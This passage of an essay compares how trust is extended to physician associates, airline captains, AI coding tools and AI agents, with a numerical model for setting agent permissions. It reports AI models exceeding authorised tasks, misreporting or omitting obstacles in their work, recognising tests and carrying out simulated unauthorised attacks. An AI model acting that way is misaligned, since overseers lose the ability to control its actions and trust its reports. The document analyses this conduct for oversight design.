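Leng found no convincing reason to abolish either role, but no case for leaving them unchanged. Her main recommendations were:

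- Rename the roles "physician assistant" and "physician assistant in anaesthesia", and use badges and clothing that distinguish physician assistants from doctors.
- Stop physician assistants from seeing patients whose problem nobody has yet diagnosed, except under national protocols.
- Require newly qualified physician assistants to spend two years in hospitals before working in general practice or mental health.
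- Give each physician assistant a named doctor as supervisor.
- Let assistants earn further responsibilities through formal certification, possibly including prescribing.

The limit on undiagnosed patients covers work that depends heavily on judgment. Emily Chesterton, aged 30, died of a blood clot in November 2022 after two appointments with a physician associate she had mistaken for a doctor. Other bereaved relatives told Leng that they would have sought further help if they had known no doctor was involved.

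The replies divided largely along professional lines. NHS England welcomed the findings in its *Response to the recommendations of the Independent Review of Physician Associates* (2025). The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, called the review an "inadequate response" to a patient safety scandal (Ireland, 2025, *PAs and AAs 'should be renamed assistants'*). The associates' union, United Medical Associate Professionals, opposed the changes and announced a legal challenge. In Leng's survey of 8,558 staff, physician associates were significantly more likely than doctors to consider certain tasks suitable for associates. Both groups had a stake in the answer, since associates' jobs depended on it and many young doctors were struggling to find training posts.

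### Captains in a hiring boom

US airlines promote by seniority, so the wait to become a captain depends on how fast the airline is growing and how many senior pilots leave. In slow years, a first officer at a regional airline might wait five years or more and start the captain's course with several times the required experience. During the hiring boom of 2022 and 2023, large airlines recruited many regional captains, so regional first officers could move up soon after reaching the legal minimum of 1,000 hours, which takes roughly two years.

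In a boom, the minimum experience can therefore become the norm, and more depends on the captain's course and checks. But an airline short of captains has a reason to give a struggling candidate another attempt. Colgan Air promoted the captain of Flight 3407 about two years after hiring him, despite his failed checks.

The wait to become a captain also shortened at some large airlines, partly because senior pilots did not want the job. Reuters reported in July 2023 that about half of United's captain vacancies over the previous year had gone unfilled. Many first officers preferred to remain in that role because new captains often have to work unpredictable schedules. Some of the junior pilots who took the vacancies had flown for years elsewhere, so a captain promoted quickly at one airline was not necessarily inexperienced. No clear evidence links the faster promotions to accidents.

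Airlines and pilots both had money at stake in the dispute over entry requirements. In 2022 the regional airline SkyWest asked to stop serving 29 small cities, citing a shortage of pilots. It also applied to run some flights under charter rules that would let it hire first officers with far fewer than 1,500 hours. The pilots' union objected on safety grounds, but a shortage also raises its members' pay. American Airlines' regional subsidiaries raised starting pay for first officers to $90 an hour that year. Manufacturers can also have a financial interest in training requirements, as Boeing did in keeping 737 MAX training short.

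### A mandate to double output

Software companies face this pressure too. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

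Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI probably did not cause the whole increase. He and colleagues estimated a gain of about 1.46 times when they compared developers with their coworkers in the same month.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
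| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, there were about 310 at the end. Based on the percentages in the table, the number that a person had commented on rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that nobody had reviewed grew much faster, from 11 to about 99.

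Even so, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. These findings are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and much of the earlier human review may have added little.

The figures cannot show that the lost review was unnecessary. Careless reviewers can make the merge rate look good, just as they can with an agent's correction rate. A reversal happens only if someone notices a problem and chooses to undo the change rather than patch it. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. A security flaw could also go unnoticed for years, and the study ended ten months after the mandate.

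The company did not seem to review AI-written code less carefully than other code. After adjusting for author, month and size, the researchers found that AI-written changes were about as likely as other changes to get a human review, drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge once review began. Human review became less common overall as the volume grew.

Data from other organisations are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made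 by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members, the reverse of what graduated entrustment would recommend.

### Amazon's disputed approval rule

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had held a mandatory meeting about outages, some of them related to AI coding tools, and that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026). In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) adds that Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in a week, one lasting six hours. An internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the line before the meeting.

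Amazon disputes much of this. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company also denies reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

The senior-approval rule therefore remains unconfirmed, though Amazon may have tightened review in other ways. NDTV cites a Business Insider report that engineers would need two reviews for each change to 335 critical systems during a 90-day "reset". If that applied to every change, with or without AI, both the report and Amazon's denial could be accurate. After a separate disruption at its cloud business in December 2025, Amazon added mandatory peer review for access to live systems, according to The Stack. GeekWire reports that Amazon blamed that disruption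 on a badly configured access role, not on its AI tool.

Even by Amazon's account, an agent contributed to an outage without changing anything itself, because a person trusted its advice. An operator that gives an agent read-only access still has to decide which of the agent's recommendations people should check before acting on them.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

AI developers also face pressure from competitors. Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026.

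Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also cited the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company might be unable to build alone.

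The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it must delay until it matches their protections. In April Anthropic clarified that it may also pause whenever it considers this appropriate. Many outsiders who follow the company closely believe that it broke its commitments, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

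Anthropic's reasoning is coherent, because a pause by one company might not reduce the overall risk. But any developer can make the same argument, and a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company that made it. An airline could not defend promoting an unready pilot to captain by saying its rivals do the same. Anthropic's pause in releases that November shows it can still hold models back, but outsiders now have less basis for predicting when it will.

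### What it costs to wait

Withholding trust can do harm too. If a prescription renewal has to wait for a physician, the patient may run out of blood pressure tablets. If a small town loses its flights, some travellers will drive instead, which is more dangerous. Staff in Leng's review said physician associates improved access and, in hospitals, provided continuity on the wards.

These harms are easy to overlook because nobody investigates an appointment that never took place. Unlike managers, regulators and safety officers may therefore face pressure to wait too long, since people will blame them for approving something that fails but seldom for a delay.

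Constant supervision can also leave professionals unready for work. In a survey Samer Mattar and colleagues published in 2013, directors of US surgical fellowships, which follow residency, judged that 30 per cent of new fellows could not remove a gallbladder independently by keyhole surgery. They considered 66 per cent unable to operate unsupervised for 30 minutes during a major procedure. These are supervisors' opinions, which have known weaknesses, and too little supervised practice may have contributed as much as too little independence. Still, a resident who never makes a decision alone will have to make the first one after graduation, possibly with nobody there to help.

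An operator can learn from letting an AI agent act alone, even if the agent itself does not. If a person approves every action, the approvals take time and the operator learns little about how well the agent works without them. The operator can find out at low risk by letting the agent act alone on tasks that are easy to reverse.

### Keeping the decision away from the pressure

Professions use several safeguards to keep the people who need the work done from deciding alone who may do it.

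| Safeguard | Example from the professions | Equivalent for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent examiner | A state board, not the employer, licenses an engineer | An outside evaluator tests the agent before it may act alone |
| Committee | Several faculty members review a resident's file | People without delivery targets judge the evidence separately, then vote |
| Legal minimum | A US airline captain needs 1,000 hours of relevant experience | The agent must complete a set number of varied cases under supervision |
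| Limit on supervisors' workload | Medicare's rules for directing anaesthesia allow one anaesthetist at most four cases at once | New work waits when reviewers reach their limit |

Examiners are rarely fully independent. Many US pilots pay a private examiner for their flight tests, and an airline's check pilots are its own employees, although the FAA authorises both. AI developers can also choose and pay their own evaluators. Anthropic's policy requires outside experts without major conflicts of interest to review its risk reports in some circumstances. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's shareholders, has had the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. This gives executives less control over the choice, but the reviews cover the general risks of Anthropic's models, not whether a particular customer's agent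 is ready to issue refunds.

A committee can stop one hurried manager from promoting an agent, but it offers less protection if all its members share the same deadline. Residency committees have this problem because their members' department may need the resident to cover nights. A company could include someone on the committee from security or customer support who would deal with the consequences of a bad decision.

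A legal minimum is harder to relax than a company's own rule, because a manager cannot waive it during a busy month. The 1,500-hour rule has survived years of lobbying, while Anthropic rewrote its own pledge after two and a half years. But a poor legal rule can last as long as a good one. No general US federal or EU law sets a minimum period of supervised work for AI agents, though the first phase of Utah's agreement with Doctronic comes close for one product. Other operators could use software to block an agent's promotion until the agent meets conditions fixed in advance, and let only someone outside the delivery team change those conditions.

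A workload limit addresses the pressure directly. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review. If five reviewers can each examine 20 changes a day properly, the agent's 101st change that needs review should wait until the next day.

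## Should permissions follow skill, stakes, record or judgment?

Even if the people who set an agent's permissions have no deadlines to meet, they still need a basis for setting them. An operator could widen permissions as the agent's task skill rises, after a run of good results, or once someone has assessed its judgment. It could also set permissions by how much harm an action might do, regardless of the agent's merits. Many schemes mix these rules, but the rules conflict when an agent is good at its work and poor at knowing when to stop.

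### The case for each rule

The argument for basing permissions on skill is largely practical. Testers can measure skill cheaply, repeat the test on every new version and compare agents on a common scale. Skill also overlaps with judgment, and supervising agents costs money. When Anthropic claims that people give models less autonomy than the models could handle, it is in effect arguing that permissions lag behind skill.

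Setting permissions according to stakes is an old idea in computer security. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the access its job requires. Operators who follow it don't have to predict how an agent will behave. Eide and Holt's scheme for robots keeps some limits in place whatever a robot's record. It also doesn't count experience in a care home towards permission to work in a private household, and it gives robots that keep learning on site a lower ceiling than robots whose software stays fixed. Such ceilings still take up reviewers' time after an agent has proved itself, and they don't prevent bad decisions within the work they allow.

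The Cloud Security Alliance, Amazon Web Services and the Digital Apprentice all rely heavily on an agent's record. A record covers complications in real work that no tester would think of, and it measures the good results the operator wants. But serious harm is rare, so a careless agent can go a long time without causing any. Eide and Holt reduce this problem by counting near misses. Under their scheme, one near miss automatically suspends a robot's authorisation, and any harm to a vulnerable person revokes it.

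Clinical supervisors, who have to decide when a resident can work unsupervised, make the best case for basing permissions on judgment. They can't tell from neat technique or a run of easy patients whether a resident will notice a warning sign alone.

### Two agents and 10,000 tasks

Suppose a company is choosing between two agents to update customer records. In 100 of every 10,000 updates, the agent should stop, for instance because the request names the wrong customer. Counting a correct stop as a completed task, agent A completes 95 per cent of tasks and agent B completes 80 per cent. But A stops in only 50 of those 100 cases, while B stops in 90.

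Let each completed task be worth 1, and let each missed stop cost *h*, the number of completed tasks needed to make up for it. Then:

Value of A = 9,500 − 50*h*

Value of B = 8,000 − 10*h*

A completes 1,500 more tasks but misses 40 more stops, so B is better only when *h* exceeds 1,500 ÷ 40, or 37.5. If each update saves $2 of staff time, the threshold is $75 per missed stop. A missed stop that changes the wrong customer's street name might cost $20 to fix, which makes *h* 10. One that sends refunds to a stranger's bank account might cost $200, which makes *h* 100.

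| Cost of a missed stop (*h*) | Value of A | Value of B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,000 | 7,900 | A |
| 37.5 | 7,625 | 7,625 | Equal |
| 100 | 4,500 | 7,000 | B |
| 500 | −15,500 | 3,000 | B |
| 1,000 | −40,500 | −2,000 | Neither |

Always choosing A for its skill loses a company 2,500 tasks' worth of value when *h* is 100, and always choosing B for its judgment loses 1,100 when *h* is 10. A company could therefore sensibly let A correct street names and B change bank details. Once *h* passes 800, even B does more harm than good, so the company should keep the approval step or withhold access.

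The agents' early records would probably mislead the company. In their first 1,000 tasks, A would miss about five stops and B about one. If one missed stop in ten causes harm that anyone notices, A has about a 59 per cent chance of a clean record, compared with 90 per cent for B. A manager who saw two clean records and A's higher completion rate would have good reason to promote A.

The company can also lower *h*. If it holds refunds for a day so staff can reverse a wrong change, the cost of a missed stop might fall from 100 to 20, and A becomes the better choice. Limits on what an agent can do therefore partly replace good judgment and let the company use a skilled agent it could not otherwise trust.

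The result depends on how often tasks call for stopping, which many operators will not know. If only 10 tasks in 10,000 called for stopping, and the agents' rates stayed the same, B would be better only when *h* exceeded 375.

The threshold also depends on why B completes fewer tasks. Suppose half of its 2,000 failures are unnecessary questions, and a person can rescue each of those tasks by answering, with the loss of a tenth of the task's value. B's total then rises by 900 and the threshold falls to 15. Developers can reduce that loss further. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes a tool that lets the model ask the user a question while continuing any work that does not depend on the answer.

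### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

OpenAI has already departed twice from the rule that permissions should follow skill, both times with GPT-6 Astra. It slowed the model's release, which began on 3 September 2026, to add safety tests, and it limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers. The model was the first to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), this means it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

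The test results explain the caution. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen that material in training, OpenAI built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found two more flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. OpenAI obtained these results with access that ordinary customers do not have. According to its safety overview, OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as potentially high risk.

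The model's greater skill therefore led to narrower permissions, the reverse of the skill rule. But OpenAI was largely guarding against misuse of the model by people, and it decided whom to trust by assessing users. The decision is a good example of setting permissions by stakes, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI was assessing the model's judgment.

The decision about the next version comes closer to that. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved the release in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests the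 model also failed to disclose accurately what it had done.

According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. GPT-6.1 Astra resembled agent A in the example, and OpenAI decided that finishing more work did not make up for the missed stops.

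This is a single decision by a company that set the standard and applied it to its own product. OpenAI was also under scrutiny over incidents involving its experimental models, so concern for its reputation may have contributed. Still, OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release a more capable model and held it back because of the model's behavior.

OpenAI has since reported on this kind of conduct in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October for GPT-6.1 Terra. The addendum has separate sections on whether the model respects warnings, respects automated review and avoids deceiving users. An operator can use results like these to compare two models' judgment instead of guessing at it from a general score.

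On 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how far a model acts as people intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on these omissions, which it calls "blocker deception".

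Poor reporting was one of the two faults that had led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company evidently does not require each new model to match its predecessor on every measure of conduct. It may have considered the omissions minor or expected other safeguards to make up for them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, though the timing does not show that competition influenced the decision.

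OpenAI kept its strictest cyber limits. At launch, it planned to offer the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a small, separately approved group.

For everyday work, OpenAI's guide combines stakes with judgment. Under the suggested instructions, as Search Engine Journal describes them, GPT-6.2 Astra should proceed on reasonable assumptions if it can reverse them later, and state what it assumed. It should ask the user when the scope of the task changes significantly, when it is blocked, when the decision belongs to the user, or before it does anything destructive or irreversible. These rules are sensible, but they depend on the agent recognising that an action is irreversible. Withholding a password works even when the agent doesn't recognise the danger.

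### Whether good judgment carries over

One objection to assessing judgment is that judgment may be specific to a domain. A surgeon who knows when to stop operating may not know when to question a bank transfer. In the Sheffield study, surgical trainees' non-technical skills carried over well between types of operation, but the study covered only surgery, and most of the operations were routine.

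Two tests of whether AI models stay within authorised limits ranked GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders, which suggests that the problem is real for AI agents. OpenAI built the first test after its agents attacked Hugging Face, to measure whether a model exceeds its limits when it faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without the safeguards used in its released products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulation to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach their targets through software that the targets rely on.

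Models may also behave differently in physical work. Eide and Holt cite a Google DeepMind study in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each broke at least 30 per cent of safety constraints when they had to reason about a robot's body, physics and images together. The models did better with text alone. Developers have since replaced all three, but a company that puts a newer model in a robot would still need to test whether it is as cautious there as it is in conversation.

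Judgment is specific to a domain, so an operator can assess it separately for each activity, as medical programmes do with entrustable professional activities (EPAs). This is not a reason to base permissions on skill instead, because skill is also specific to a domain, and an agent that writes excellent code may be poor at payroll.

### Whether anyone can measure it well enough

The Sheffield study found that human ratings of judgment are noisy, so an operator would be right to distrust a manager's impression that an agent "seems careful". But much of the noise comes from raters, and in a well-designed test an operator can tell from the log alone whether the agent stopped before it changed the record. Operators need several raters only for the ambiguous cases.

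Testers can also repeat the exercise more often than any surgical programme could. Suppose the company stages 20 varied cases in which an agent should stop, and the agent must stop in at least 15 to pass. Agent A, which stops half the time, has about a 2 per cent chance of passing by luck. Agent B, which stops about 90 per cent of the time, has about a 1 per cent chance of failing. To distinguish reliably between agents that stop in 90 and 95 per cent of cases, the company would need to test each on more than 400 cases, and even more if an agent tends to fail on the same kinds of case.

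Judgment can therefore be measured well enough to identify an agent like A, but not precisely enough to rank good agents closely. This favors a pass mark for each activity over a single score that grants a little more authority with every point.

### Conduct when nobody is watching

An assessor sees how an agent behaves during the assessment, but the permission covers work that nobody will watch. This matters little for skill, because an agent cannot pass a sound test of skill without having it. It matters more for judgment, because a good result shows that the agent can work out when it should stop, but not that it will stop when nobody is checking. Similarly, a doctor may clean her hands before every patient while an inspector is on the ward, but not after the inspector leaves.

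Judgment may become harder to test as it improves, because an agent that is good at noticing what matters in a situation may also be good at noticing that someone is testing it. An agent's record does not avoid this problem if the agent built it while a person was approving each action.

No assessment can remove this doubt, but an operator can reduce it by gathering evidence from ordinary work. Unannounced checks and random reviews should continue after the approval step has gone, because that is when a change in conduct would appear. The operator can also limit how much depends on conduct staying the same. If staff can undo everything the agent can do alone, they will lose some time and money before a review finds worse behaviour, but a review will come too late if the agent has wiped the only copy of a database. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to allow irreversible actions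 because of good results, and a much weaker reason to ignore those results when deciding about reversible ones.

### Conscience, reputation and liability

Professions rely on more than assessment to keep people careful. A doctor working alone at night may hold back from a risky step because harming a patient would trouble her conscience, because colleagues would think less of her, or because she could lose her licence. An AI agent may have none of these reasons. Training can make it behave as if it had them, but an operator has no independent way to confirm that the behaviour will last under pressure.

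Reputation and liability can still influence the people and companies behind an agent, as long as they bear the cost of the harm it does. In Zhang and Xu's economic model, they often do not. Some of the harm falls on online platforms, other users and the people they deal with, so the agent's provider gains only part of the benefit of making it safer and invests too little in safety.

In Zhang and Xu's model, letting users delegate freely works better when the agent's capability creates most of the value, while giving the platform control works better when harm to third parties outweighs that value. This resembles the choice between A and B, although Zhang and Xu illustrate their model with invented values and do not estimate it from real disputes.

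The example of the two agents shows how this can distort an operator's decision. Suppose a missed stop costs 100, but the company pays only a fifth of that and its customers bear the rest. To the company, A is worth 8,500 and B 7,800, so it chooses A. When everyone's losses are counted, A is worth 4,500 and B 7,000. Better tests of judgment would not change the company's choice, because it could know exactly how often A fails to stop and still profit more from A than from B. A law or contract that made the company pay its customers' losses would lead it to choose B.
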